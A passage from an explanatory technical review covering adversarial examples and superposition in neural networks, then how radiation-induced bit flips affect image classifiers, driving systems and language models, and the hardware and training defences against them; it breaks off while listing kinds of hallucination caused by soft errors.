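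The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is weaker because Gorton and Lewis could not change its superposition directly. Instead, they measured superposition in versions with different amounts of adversarial training, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct activations from a small number of features. Its reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust versions, which suggests that those versions use less superposition. Projected gradient descent also raised the number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, although the one-step fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. But an autoencoder might need extra features for any unfamiliar pattern of activations, whether or not interference caused it.

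Superposition could also help explain why attacks transfer between networks. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that the transfer rate in small artificial networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature directions became more alike. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. If superposition is a major cause, more training pictures alone would not solve the problem, because they do not give the network more dimensions. The network would need to become larger or store fewer features.

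Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine this explanation with fragile patterns. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a network discard fragile features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition. Elimadi trained small networks on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which represented fragile patterns. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested. An ordinarily trained network kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

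The experiment almost guarantees this result because a weak feature could never exceed 0.2, while the attacker could make a change with a total length of roughly 0.9 or more, enough to overwhelm any weak feature. The networks also reconstructed lists of numbers rather than classifying anything. The proposal is plausible but still needs a test on a real classifier whose fragile features are not just the weakest ones.

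### What recent work on single neurons adds

Some recent findings cast doubt on how much superposition real networks contain. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation for why neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata blames flaws in that network's design, and found that nearly all last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in networks with later design improvements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also treat neurons as units that can be described concisely in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Owen Lewis, one of those colleagues, co-wrote the 2025 paper that blamed superposition for adversarial examples.

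In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic found that a neuron in a language model contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

These results weaken some of the older evidence for superposition, but they do not rule out a role for it in adversarial examples. The theory predicts little interference on typical inputs and a lot on inputs optimised to cause it, so interference could be rare in a sample and still be common under attack. Features can also overlap outside the neurons. Stevinson and colleagues point out that one version of Llama 3 chooses among more than 128,000 text fragments using a list of only 4,096 numbers.

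Cammarata's view is also disputed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that larger language models need more neurons for each fragment of text, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. To settle whether superposition matters for attacks, researchers would have to attack a network whose neurons each seem to have one job and check whether unrelated neurons still together produce a wrong answer.

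### Near-unlimited data and realistic attacks

Nobody can collect unlimited photographs or say exactly which altered ones are still realistic. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) avoided both problems by using pictures of curves on a grid of 60 by 60 pixels. A program drew each curve from a list of hidden numbers and could always compute whether the curve crossed itself. A network trained on 66 million different pictures to detect self-crossing curves classified 98.75% of new pictures correctly.

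They also measured how difficult each picture was. They changed its hidden numbers until the curve gained or lost a crossing, and used the smallest change that worked to estimate the picture's distance from the true boundary between the classes. Among the network's ordinary mistakes, 53% lay within the shortest distance they tested, compared with 6% of pictures in general. Many of these curves were hard for people too, for example because they only just crossed themselves.

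They then attacked the network in two ways. One attack changed pixels freely, with a total change of Euclidean length 0.15, which is very hard to see. The other changed only the hidden numbers, so the result was always a picture the program could have drawn.

| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
| Ordinary | Hidden numbers only (most damaging size) | 94.8% |
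| Ordinary | Pixels | 12.86% |
| With random noise added to the pixels | Pixels | 92.84% |

The pixel attack worked on both easy and difficult pictures, so it caused errors almost everywhere, not just near the true boundary. Training on near-unlimited ordinary data had made the network reliable on realistic pictures, even when an attacker chose them, but left it very unreliable on pictures just outside that set. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) suggests one explanation, which is that realistic images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible images. The network learns from training data where to separate the classes on that surface, but beyond it the network's boundary can tilt and pass very close to correctly classified pictures.

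Noise training worked so well here because the network learned from pictures off the surface. The noise was typically 32 times as long as the attack. Sutton and colleagues found that noise training hardly helped on CIFAR-10, but Kindermans and Staats had far more pictures and perfectly accurate labels. They do not expect the method to keep working as images get larger. With 120 by 120 pixel images and an attack twice as long, accuracy under attack fell to 88.52%. They predict that networks trained on a larger, cleaner version of ImageNet would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

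Attacks confined to realistic inputs can still succeed. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) describes networks that sort points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. Attacks that stayed on the spheres succeeded even when the ordinary error rate was below one in 10 million. Kindermans and Staats reply that such points are not pictures or sounds, so no change to them can count as imperceptible. The problem also has no borderline cases, because the two spheres never touch. Kindermans and Staats's own result seems more relevant to photographs, but it comes from one kind of drawing and one simple question.

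### Telling two kinds of unfamiliar input apart

If a network's training data included no electric scooters, a picture of one is unlike that data, and so is a picture altered by an attacker. People may easily recognise both, and both can lie far from any true boundary between classes. The finding that ordinary mistakes cluster near that boundary applies to a network trained on so much data that few coverage gaps remain.

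It is more useful to distinguish inputs by whether they turn up without anyone searching for them. Scooters appear in street recordings, so a developer who records enough streets will get examples of them. Recordings will almost never contain the faint pattern that fools a given network, so the developer needs adversarial training to cover such patterns. If omitting adversarial training counts as insufficient training, then adversarial vulnerability is partly a result of insufficient training. It still differs from an ordinary coverage gap, because the missing pictures do not occur in use until an attacker makes them.

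The distinction becomes less clear when attackers restrict themselves to realistic inputs. An attacker who looks for an angle from which a network cannot recognise a chair is searching for a coverage gap, and training on more photographs of chairs from odd angles would make the search harder. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) cites a 2019 claim by Stutz and colleagues that adversarial examples within the realistic set are simply generalisation errors, meaning ordinary mistakes on new inputs. The sticker attacks on traffic signs are an intermediate case. A camera can record the sticker like any other object, but a developer would be very unlikely to find that design on a street before an attacker put it there.

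## One flipped bit in an image classifier, compared with its ordinary mistakes

Most flipped bits don't change an image classifier's answer, but when one does, the new answer is often absurd. *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures* (Laskar, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) found that such changes were two to four times as likely as ordinary mistakes to be dangerous for a driverless car. But they are so much rarer that, by a rough calculation, ordinary mistakes still account for almost all the dangerous answers.

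### How a particle flips a bit

Cosmic rays steadily produce neutrons in the atmosphere. Most pass through a chip, but occasionally one hits an atom and knocks out charged fragments, which leave a trail of electric charge in the silicon. If a memory cell collects more than a critical amount of this charge, its bit flips. The cell will still correctly store the next value that the chip writes to it.

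*Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues, 2022) gives the natural rate as 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour. It estimates that this causes about one error every three to four years in a modern GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large networks. One particle can also flip several neighbouring bits. The simulations in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) assume that about a third of strikes do so.

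### What the flip does to a number

The effect depends mostly on which bit flips. Many networks use 32-bit floating point, which works like scientific notation with powers of two. One bit s gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent e, and 23 bits give a fraction m between 0 and 1:

value = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m)

For 0.5, s = 0, e = 126 and m = 0. The top exponent bit is worth 128 and is currently 0, so flipping it raises e to 254. The value becomes

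2^(254 − 127) = 2^127 ≈ 1.7 × 10³⁸

The last fraction bit is worth 2⁻²³. Flipping it changes the value by 2⁻¹ × 2⁻²³, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

| Bit of 0.5 that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Last exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

Only one of the 32 bits, the top exponent bit, turns 0.5 into an enormous number when flipped. The second exponent bit is already 1, so flipping it shrinks the value almost to zero, which a network can usually tolerate. Every number between −2 and 2 has a 0 as its top exponent bit, and most values in a network are small, so the top bit is nearly always the dangerous one. If flips are equally likely in all 32 positions, about 3% of them hit it.

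In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) tested the effects of flipped bits by fault injection, or deliberately corrupting values to see what happens. They simulated four image classifiers running on specialised chips, using six number formats. In the floating-point formats, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the answer, and flips from 0 to 1 were worse than flips from 1 to 0.

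A format with a smaller range limits the damage. In 16-bit floating point, which has five exponent bits, the worst flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. For one network, 1.62% of faults changed the answer in the 32-bit format and 0.28% in the 16-bit format, according to *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a 2025 retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues on the earlier study.

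The contrast was greatest between two 32-bit fixed-point formats, which have no exponent and reserve a set number of bits for the whole-number part of a value. With 21 such bits, one flip can change a value by about a million, and 7.19% of faults changed the answer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. With five, the largest change is 16, and the share of faults that changed the answer was about 240 times smaller. Choosing a format with no more range than the network needs is therefore an easy way to protect it.

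### How an error spreads or disappears

Each unit that receives a wrong activation multiplies it by a weight. If the weight is 0.01, an error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ becomes 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and has no practical effect, while an error of 10³⁸ becomes 10³⁶ and is far larger than everything the unit adds to it.

Two common operations remove many errors as they pass through the network. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, erases even a huge error if it is negative. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small area of the picture, so a corrupted value disappears unless it is the largest. Li and colleagues found that these operations masked about 84% of faults in AlexNet before the last layer. Of the faults that did reach that layer, only about 5.5% changed the top answer. A huge positive error passes through both operations, and the size of an error mattered more than the number of activations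 it affected.

The chance that a flipped bit changes the answer also depends on the layer. AlexNet's first two layers each end with a normalisation step, which rescales every value according to its neighbours and so shrinks an outlier. Faults in those layers rarely changed the answer. Faults in the last layers changed it more often, because every unit there feeds every unit in the next layer and few steps remain in which the error could disappear. In networks without the normalisation step, faults changed the answer at fairly even rates across the convolutional layers, which scan the picture for local patterns.

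A small network can be much more fragile. In a simulated chip's main buffer, from which the chip reads the same value many times, 0.16% of faults changed AlexNet's answer, but 69.7% changed the answer of a five-layer CIFAR-10 network. The smaller network had no normalisation and few layers in which an error could die out. Li and colleagues' retrospective reports that between about 0.1% and 1% of faults changed the answer in later and larger image networks. These studies used different formats and injected faults in different places, so they do not give a single rate for all networks.

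### The Iowa experiment

Laskar and colleagues investigated whether soft errors deserve attention, given how many mistakes networks make anyway. They tested 30 image classifiers: 12 on ImageNet, 13 on CIFAR-100 and 5 on German traffic signs. For each model, they recorded its ordinary mistakes on about 10,000 pictures. They then injected 3,000 random faults into runs on pictures it had classified correctly and 3,000 into runs on pictures it had misclassified. Each run had one fault, which flipped a single bit in the output of a randomly chosen layer.

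| Pictures | Faults that changed the answer, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.6% to 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8% to 2.2% |
| Traffic signs | 0.6% to 1.6% |

These shares are consistent with the rough figure of 3% for a flip in the top exponent bit, though masking and flips in other bits also affect them.

To judge severity, Laskar and colleagues grouped the ImageNet and CIFAR-100 classes by how a driverless car should react to them. They made separate safety groups for people, large animals, two-wheelers, four-wheelers and large outdoor structures, plus one for emergency vehicles in ImageNet. They classed household objects and small animals as harmless. A mistake counted as dangerous if the network confused something in a safety group with a harmless object or with a member of another safety group. For example, mistaking a bus for an albatross is dangerous, but mistaking it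 for a taxi is harmless because both are in the same group.

| | Dangerous share of changed answers after a fault | Ratio to the dangerous share of ordinary mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (12 models) | about 26% | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (13 models) | about 37% | 2.3 |

The ratios imply that about 6.3% of ordinary mistakes on ImageNet and about 16% on CIFAR-100 were dangerous. Without faults, one CIFAR-100 network mistook buses mostly for trams, pickup trucks and tanks, but with faults it labelled a tank as a keyboard, a clock, a trout and an apple.

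The grouping is debatable in places. Trees count as harmless objects, although a car should not drive into one. Mistaking a flower for a boy also counts as harmless because it only makes the car too cautious, but sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Because the same rules apply to both kinds of mistake, they probably distort the ratio less than the shares.

### Testing the comparison

Laskar and colleagues judged ordinary mistakes against the true label, but judged answers after a fault against the network's fault-free answer. The two standards are the same for pictures that the network had classified correctly, but they can give odd results for the rest. One network had mistaken a man for a chimpanzee and, after a fault, mistook him for a mushroom. This counted as a new dangerous confusion, although the network had already failed to recognise a person. Another network had mistaken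 a street sign for a parking meter, and two of the faults corrected the answer.

This seems to have made little difference to the ImageNet result. The dangerous share ranged from 10% to 38% across models for pictures classified correctly, where the problem cannot arise, and from 14% to 36% for the other pictures. Much of the variation between models could be chance, since 3,000 faults typically changed only about 55 answers. The combined ImageNet share is much more precise because it is based on about 1,300 changed answers.

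The choice of pictures affects the result more. About 30% of the sampled ImageNet pictures belonged to a safety group. If a fault made the network answer at random, the answer would nearly always fall outside the right group, so slightly under 30% of changed answers would be dangerous. The measured share was 26%. On CIFAR-100, about 40 of the 100 classes appear to belong to safety groups, and random wrong answers would be dangerous about 36% of the time. The measured share was 37%.

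A fault that changes the answer seems to destroy most of the information about what is in the picture, while ordinary mistakes are usually close to the correct answer. The 26% would therefore not carry over to a road, where a larger share of the objects are people and vehicles. The share of dangerous mistakes would be higher there for soft errors, and probably for ordinary mistakes too, so the ratio of 4.1 could rise or fall.

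The wrong answers are not perfectly random, however. In a published sample of 58 changed answers from one ImageNet network, 17 were "tench", a freshwater fish that is the first class in ImageNet's usual numbering. A huge value can turn all the scores into invalid numbers, and a program looking for the highest score may then return the first class. If that is the explanation, a check for invalid scores would catch many of these failures.

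### How often each kind of mistake happens

The ratio of 4.1 compares the severity of wrong answers, but comparing risk also requires their frequency. Engineers measure hardware failures in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. According to the retrospective by Li and colleagues, the strictest level of ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in cars, allows fewer than 10 FIT from soft errors for the whole chip that runs the network.

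The following calculation uses rounded figures from the ImageNet experiment, except for the fault rate and the number of images per second, which are assumed.

| | Soft errors | Ordinary mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 1,000 faults per billion hours (assumed) | 30 images per second (assumed), or 108,000 per hour |
| Share that gives a changed or wrong answer | 2% | 25% |
| Share of those that is dangerous | 26% | 6.3% |
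| Dangerous answers | about 5 per billion hours | about 1,700 per hour |

Soft errors would thus use up half of the 10 FIT budget, yet a single car would have a dangerous one only about every 22,000 years of continuous operation. Ordinary mistakes would produce a dangerous answer every two seconds, about 300 billion times as often, so no plausible correction to the 26% or the 6.3% could make soft errors the more frequent cause of dangerous answers.

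The fault rate is the weakest number on the soft-error side. One error every three to four years, the estimate of Cavagnero and colleagues, is roughly 30,000 FIT. With the same 2% and 26%, that gives about 156 FIT, well over the budget. The rate also depends on how much unprotected memory a chip has. Li and colleagues calculate it as

FIT = (raw faults per megabit) × (megabits) × (probability that a fault changes the answer)

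The estimated raw error rate is 20.49 FIT per megabit. The simulated chip's main buffer holds about 6.1 megabits, and its estimated failure rate is 0.2 FIT when running AlexNet and 87 FIT when running the five-layer network.

However, a 25% error rate is far too high for a driving system. The five traffic-sign networks in the Iowa experiment misclassified only 1% to 2.5% of pictures. At 1%, the calculation still gives about 68 dangerous answers an hour.

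The calculation also treats each image separately. A real car's camera captures the same object in many successive images, and if the network misclassifies it in only one, object-tracking software can ignore the mistake. A network with a coverage gap may misclassify the object in all of them, so the 1,700 dangerous frames could come from many brief errors or a few long ones. A flipped activation normally affects one image, or about 33 milliseconds, so a car that can handle ordinary single-image mistakes should also handle a flipped activation. A flipped weight can affect every later image too, but the Iowa experiment did not test flipped weights.

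With a fleet of ten million cars on the road at any moment, 5 FIT per car would mean one dangerous soft error about every 20 hours. Ordinary mistakes would increase by the same factor, but manufacturers can find and reduce those through testing, whereas nobody can predict when a particle will strike.

### From a wrong output to a crash

Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, had two neural networks each drive a simulated car with corrupted weights. They flipped two bits of one weight at a time, because standard error-correcting memory can detect a double flip but cannot repair it. The weight stayed corrupted for the whole drive.

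Of 1,000 random faults in Learning by Cheating, a research system that drives without a human, 5.9% led to an accident, while none of the fault-free drives did. Two random flips in a 32-bit number include the top exponent bit 6.25% of the time, which is close to the accident rate, so that bit may account for most of the accidents. In OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that people use in real cars, 2.6% of random faults led to a hazard such as following too closely, and only 0.1% led to an accident. OpenPilot handed control back to the driver in 21.4% of the runs.

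The result for Learning by Cheating looks worse than Jha's finding that random transient faults had almost no effect on the safety of an autonomous vehicle. This could be because Learning by Cheating, unlike the system Jha tested, has no alerts or safety checks to catch a bad output. Every hazard that random faults caused in it ended in an accident.

### What radiation tests add

Injecting one flipped bit is convenient, but a real particle may have a different effect. Researchers check this by putting a working chip in a neutron beam intense enough to deliver years of natural radiation exposure in hours.

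According to Cavagnero and colleagues, earlier beam experiments and detailed chip simulations showed that one fault in a GPU often corrupts many values in a layer's output, either in a block, along a line or scattered. When they injected such faults into a standard CIFAR-10 network, more than 37.5% caused a wrong prediction. In the Iowa experiment, at most 4% of faults changed the answer. The networks and data differ, but the comparison suggests that testing only single flips in activations can understate the harm from a particle strike on the circuits that do the calculations.

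*Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes a more direct test on a different kind of network, whose units exchange brief pulses. The network classified handwritten digits while running on a reprogrammable chip in the beam at ChipIR, a British neutron facility. In runs of about 20 minutes, accuracy stayed near its initial 82%. In two of the six runs that lasted about four hours, it fell abruptly. The network was still learning during the long runs, so an error could also have affected what it learned. The drops may have come from faults outside the stored weights. The team's simulations had not included such faults.

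Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, give another reason for caution about single flips. They simulated defects in the logic of a data-centre GPU and found that fewer than 40% of the resulting bit-flip corruptions involved just one bit. Flips were also less common in the exponent than in the fraction, so an experiment that gives every bit the same chance of flipping may exaggerate the worst case. But their defects were permanent, and they accept flipped memory bits as a reasonable model for temporary faults. Laskar and colleagues cite earlier work in which multiple flips behaved much like single ones. The disagreement with Cavagnero and colleagues probably depends on where the particle strikes, because a memory cell holds one value, while a circuit that controls or feeds many calculations can corrupt all of them.

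### Protecting stored numbers

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with the data. Each check bit records whether a particular set of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the chip reads the data, it recomputes the check bits. If a single bit has flipped, the pattern of mismatches shows which one, and the chip flips it back. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, explain that GPU memory typically has 16 check bits for every 256 data bits. The usual code corrects any single flip in such a block and detects any double flip.

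Error-correcting memory removes most of the risk from isolated flips in stored values, but it cannot repair larger clusters of errors or protect a value while the processor is calculating with it. Ma and Bloom add that the ordinary commercial chips in small satellites typically have no error-correcting memory.

To find out how many errors a network can stand, Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights and activations of ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier. They used a 16-bit format that keeps the eight exponent bits of the 32-bit one. Accuracy hardly changed at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁹, meaning that each bit had a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. At 10⁻⁸ some runs collapsed, and at 10⁻⁷ most had almost no correct answers. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, or 400 million bits, so 10⁻⁷ means about 40 flipped weight bits, of which two or three are top exponent bits.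 (Language models failed at still lower rates.)

RangeGuard, proposed by Ko and colleagues, uses the same 16 check bits to protect only the rough size of each number. It divides the possible values into ranges and encodes which range each number belongs to. It doesn't correct a flip that leaves a number in its range, since that does little harm. If a flip moves a number to another range, the memory recovers the right range and substitutes a typical value from it. In a simple version with four ranges, a weight of 0.3 that had become 10³⁸ would be reset to 0.5.

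In simulations with clusters of up to 32 wrong bits, ResNet-50 stayed close to its normal accuracy up to a bit error rate of 10⁻⁷, about ten times the rate at which it failed without protection. The extra delay in reading memory slowed a simulated GPU by 0.008% on average. A repaired number is only approximately right, so data that must be exact still need the ordinary code.

### Limiting and catching errors during the calculation

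Range restriction applies a similar idea to activations. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, record the largest activations a network produces on its training data and insert steps that reduce anything larger to that limit. An activation of 10³⁸ might become 50, which the rest of the network can often tolerate. In one driving network, a fault changed the steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°. With range restriction, the angle was 156.91°.

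Across the classifiers tested, the share of faults that changed the answer fell from 14.92% to 0.44%, with no loss of accuracy. The method added about 0.5% to the computation. Speed matters because a car may have only 33 milliseconds per image, and one cited object detector already used 25.5 of them. Genuine activations rarely exceeded the limits. In one network, only 5 of 50,000 new pictures produced any that did. The method cannot help when a wrong value stays within the normal range.

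Some activation functions have a built-in limit on their output. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) compares activation functions mathematically and ranks these bounded ones above ReLU for resisting large errors, because ReLU passes large positive values on unchanged. Ma and Bloom warn that clipping suits classifiers better than networks that estimate a quantity, such as a distance. A classifier is correct as long as the right answer scores highest, but the accuracy of an estimate depends on the exact size of the activations.

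Checksums detect wrong arithmetic even when the result looks normal. Take a layer with two units, whose weights are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and inputs of 5 and 6. The outputs before the activation function are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. The chip can get the same total by adding the two weights for each input, which gives (4, 6), and multiplying these sums by the inputs: 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. If the two totals differ by more than rounding can explain, there was an error and the chip can repeat the calculation. For a large layer, this check takes much less computation than calculating all the outputs twice.

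Many of these repeats are unnecessary, since most errors would have vanished anyway. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing* that the risk depends on the picture as well as the layer, and that easy pictures tolerate more errors. They trained a small network to predict which pictures and layers need strict checking. This preserved accuracy and cut the computing overhead by 42% on average, compared with protection that treats every picture alike.

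Chip designers can also strengthen the small storage cells inside the processor, which memory codes do not cover. Li and colleagues calculated that strengthening these cells, especially those that hold the most sensitive bits, would cut the failure rate from them a hundredfold and increase cell area by 20% to 25%.

### Training a network to tolerate faults

Fault-aware training corrupts activations or weights during training so that the network learns to give the right answer anyway. Cavagnero and colleagues injected about 3.75 million faults while training their CIFAR-10 network, using patterns from beam experiments. They also capped every activation at six and moved the cap ahead of the normalisation step, so that extreme values could not distort the averages used there. Together, these changes cut wrong predictions caused by faults from more than 37.5% to 3.7%. Training took about 70 minutes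 instead of 50, and the finished network ran as fast as before with almost the same accuracy. The benefit depends on whether the injected faults resemble those that will occur in the chip, and Cavagnero and colleagues report that training with single flipped bits had no noticeable effect.

Ma and Bloom combine this kind of training with repairs made while the network runs. Their training pushes each row of weights towards a smooth pattern. If a weight later departs sharply from that pattern, the program estimates its proper value from the undamaged weights in the row, without a spare copy. They tested the method on six tasks that involve estimating numbers, simulating radiation damage to 8-bit weights.

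If the user accepts a 5% increase in error, the method lets a network run a median of 2.04 times as long before its memory needs a fresh copy of the weights, compared with 1.62 times for standard error-correcting memory. At a 50% increase, the factors were 1.96 and 1.07, probably because damage that a single-flip code cannot repair had built up by then. These gains cannot be applied directly to image classifiers, because a classifier can absorb many small errors without changing its answer, and storing weights in 8 bits already prevents a flip from turning 0.5 into 10³⁸.

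## Bit flips in language models while they answer

A flipped activation in a language model can spoil the rest of a long answer, because the model generates each piece of text from the pieces before it, whereas a flip in an image classifier normally spoils the answer for only one picture. Most single flips do no visible harm, but some can produce gibberish or a fluent wrong answer that looks like one of the model's ordinary mistakes. There seems to be no published count of how often this happens to real users.

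### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It starts by processing the whole prompt at once and saving intermediate results for every token in a store called the key-value cache. It then computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and picks the first token of the answer. After that it runs again for each further token, using the token it has just picked and the cached results for the earlier ones. If it always picks the highest score, then

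tₖ₊₁ = the highest-scoring token, given the prompt and t₁, t₂, …, tₖ

Deployed services often add some randomness to this choice. Researchers usually switch the randomness off so that any change in the text must come from the fault they injected.

In each run, the numbers pass through a stack of similar blocks, about 30 in a model with several billion weights. An attention step in each block combines information from different tokens, and another step then processes each token separately. Normalisation steps between them often shrink outliers, as they do in AlexNet.

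### How one wrong value spreads

Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, traced two faults through a model. When they corrupted a single activation, the error spread across the numbers for one token, and the next normalisation step masked it. When they corrupted a stored weight, the error appeared in every token's results, because they were all calculated using that weight, and then spread to the entire output of the next layer.

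An error that survives to the last layer may change which token has the highest score. If the fault was in an activation, the hardware may be working correctly again by the next token, but the wrong token stays in the text and the model continues from it. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a plus sign in the second step of a mathematics solution became a minus sign. The later steps and the final answer used the wrong result.

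Many token changes make no difference, such as "thus" in place of "so". Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected 100 faults at every fourth token of one solution, from the 4th to the 64th. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most positions but fell by up to 10% at two. They suspect that the critical tokens include the numbers used in the calculation. Sun and colleagues found that models were more resilient on reasoning tasks when they wrote out their steps, because they could sometimes recover from a wrong token.

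Sun and colleagues injected more than 13 million faults, one per answer, and measured an average fall in performance of 2.28%. The fall was 1.65% on multiple-choice questions and 3.2% on tasks that require longer text. The worst case was 13.09%, for a model solving mathematics problems with a corrupted weight. They flipped two bits in each weight they corrupted, because the error-correcting memory in data-centre GPUs repairs single flips.

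### When during an answer a fault does most harm

Huang and colleagues tested three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights on 13 tasks. They flipped one bit per answer, in an activation or a weight, and chose when the fault began. The table shows the average fall in accuracy for four of the tasks, in percentage points, first for a flipped activation and then for a flipped weight.

| Task | While processing the prompt | At the first token | At a later token |
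|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.9 / 1.7 | 4.2 / 0.6 | 0 / 0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8 / 1.9 | 1.3 / 2.2 | 0.8 / 1.0 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 1.1 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.0 | 1.3 / 1.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 2.3 / 4.2 | 4.0 / 5.0 | 0.4 / 0.6 |

They conclude that the first two stages are the most vulnerable. This is partly due to the choice of tasks. Nine of the 13 are multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, where the first token is the answer and a later fault can hardly matter. The programming results support the conclusion better, but in mathematics the gap between early and later faults is small. Some of the later faults also came after the useful part of a short answer, where they could do no harm.

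Small differences in the table are not very reliable. For example, a weight corrupted while the model processes the prompt should stay wrong throughout the answer, yet in all the mathematics and programming tasks it did slightly less harm than one corrupted later, at the first token.

The table also shows the harm per fault, not where most of the harm would occur. HumanEval answers could run to 512 tokens, so there were up to 511 later steps for every first token. If activation faults strike each step equally often, the later steps would produce about

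(511 × 0.44) / 3.95 ≈ 57

times as many wrong programs as the first step. Huang and colleagues propose computing the first token twice and comparing the results, which caught 82% of the harmful activation faults they injected in the first two stages. For long answers, that check would miss most of the problem.

### Which bits and which parts of the model matter

As in image classifiers, flipping the top exponent bit does the most damage. When Huang and colleagues flipped it in an activation, one model's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 84% to 63%. Flips at the other 15 positions left accuracy between 80% and 93%. Some of those figures are above the fault-free 84%, so chance must explain part of the spread.

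They also found, as Li and colleagues had for AlexNet, that faults in later layers did more harm. The last three or four blocks were the most vulnerable, though the difference was only one or two points on one of their tests. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in six smaller models. In one, the first block was by far the most vulnerable, and in others the weak blocks were scattered. But in all six, the final layer, which computes the token scores, was more vulnerable than the other main components.

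A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. A flipped weight in an idle expert has no effect. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a weight corrupted during prompt processing lowered such a model's score on a science test by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 for an ordinary model from the same series. Sun and colleagues tested a different pair of models and found the mixture-of-experts model less resilient than the ordinary one on multiple-choice questions, but more resilient on longer answers. They attribute the multiple-choice result to long prompts, which send some tokens through the faulty expert, and the resulting error then changes the choices of later routers.

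Neither comparison accounts for model size. Huang and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model has 41.9 billion weights, and the ordinary one has 3.8 billion. At the same bit error rate, the mixture-of-experts model would have 11 times as many flips, which outweighs halving the harm from each flip.

### Crashes and silent changes

Chai and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to individual GPU instructions, because flipping them only in weights and activations leaves out the numbers a chip uses to organise its work, such as memory addresses. They counted a run as abnormal if it crashed or if any token differed from the output without faults. On average, 21.7% of runs were abnormal with one fault and 85.6% with eight.

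That steep rise does not mean that faults make each other worse. If each of eight faults independently had a 21.7% chance of causing trouble, the share of abnormal runs would be

1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ ≈ 85.9%

Eight faults in one answer is also unrealistic. Sun and colleagues injected one fault per answer because an answer takes seconds at most, which makes a second fault extremely unlikely.

Many of the abnormal runs were crashes. When Chai and colleagues flipped low-order bits, about 17% of runs crashed and fewer than 1% finished with changed text. A corrupted address often points to memory that the program is not allowed to use, and the GPU then stops the program. The user has to wait for a new answer but does not get a wrong one. But flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number silently changed the output in up to about 24% of runs for some models.

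The studies disagree about which tasks suffer most. GSM8K was among the most robust tasks for Chai and colleagues and the most vulnerable for Sun and colleagues. Chai and colleagues used a single example from each set of problems, so their ranking of tasks is weak evidence.

### When a corrupted answer looks like a hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no support in the prompt. People usually blame hallucinations on the model's training or on the way it picks tokens. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, investigated whether hardware can cause them too. They flipped random bits in the stored weights of models with about 1 to 8 billion weights, which then solved competition mathematics or programming problems. They sorted the corrupted answers into four kinds:

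- garbled or endlessly repeated tokens
- switching between languages, such as English and Chinese
- readable text with faulty logic
- stopping before the answer is complete

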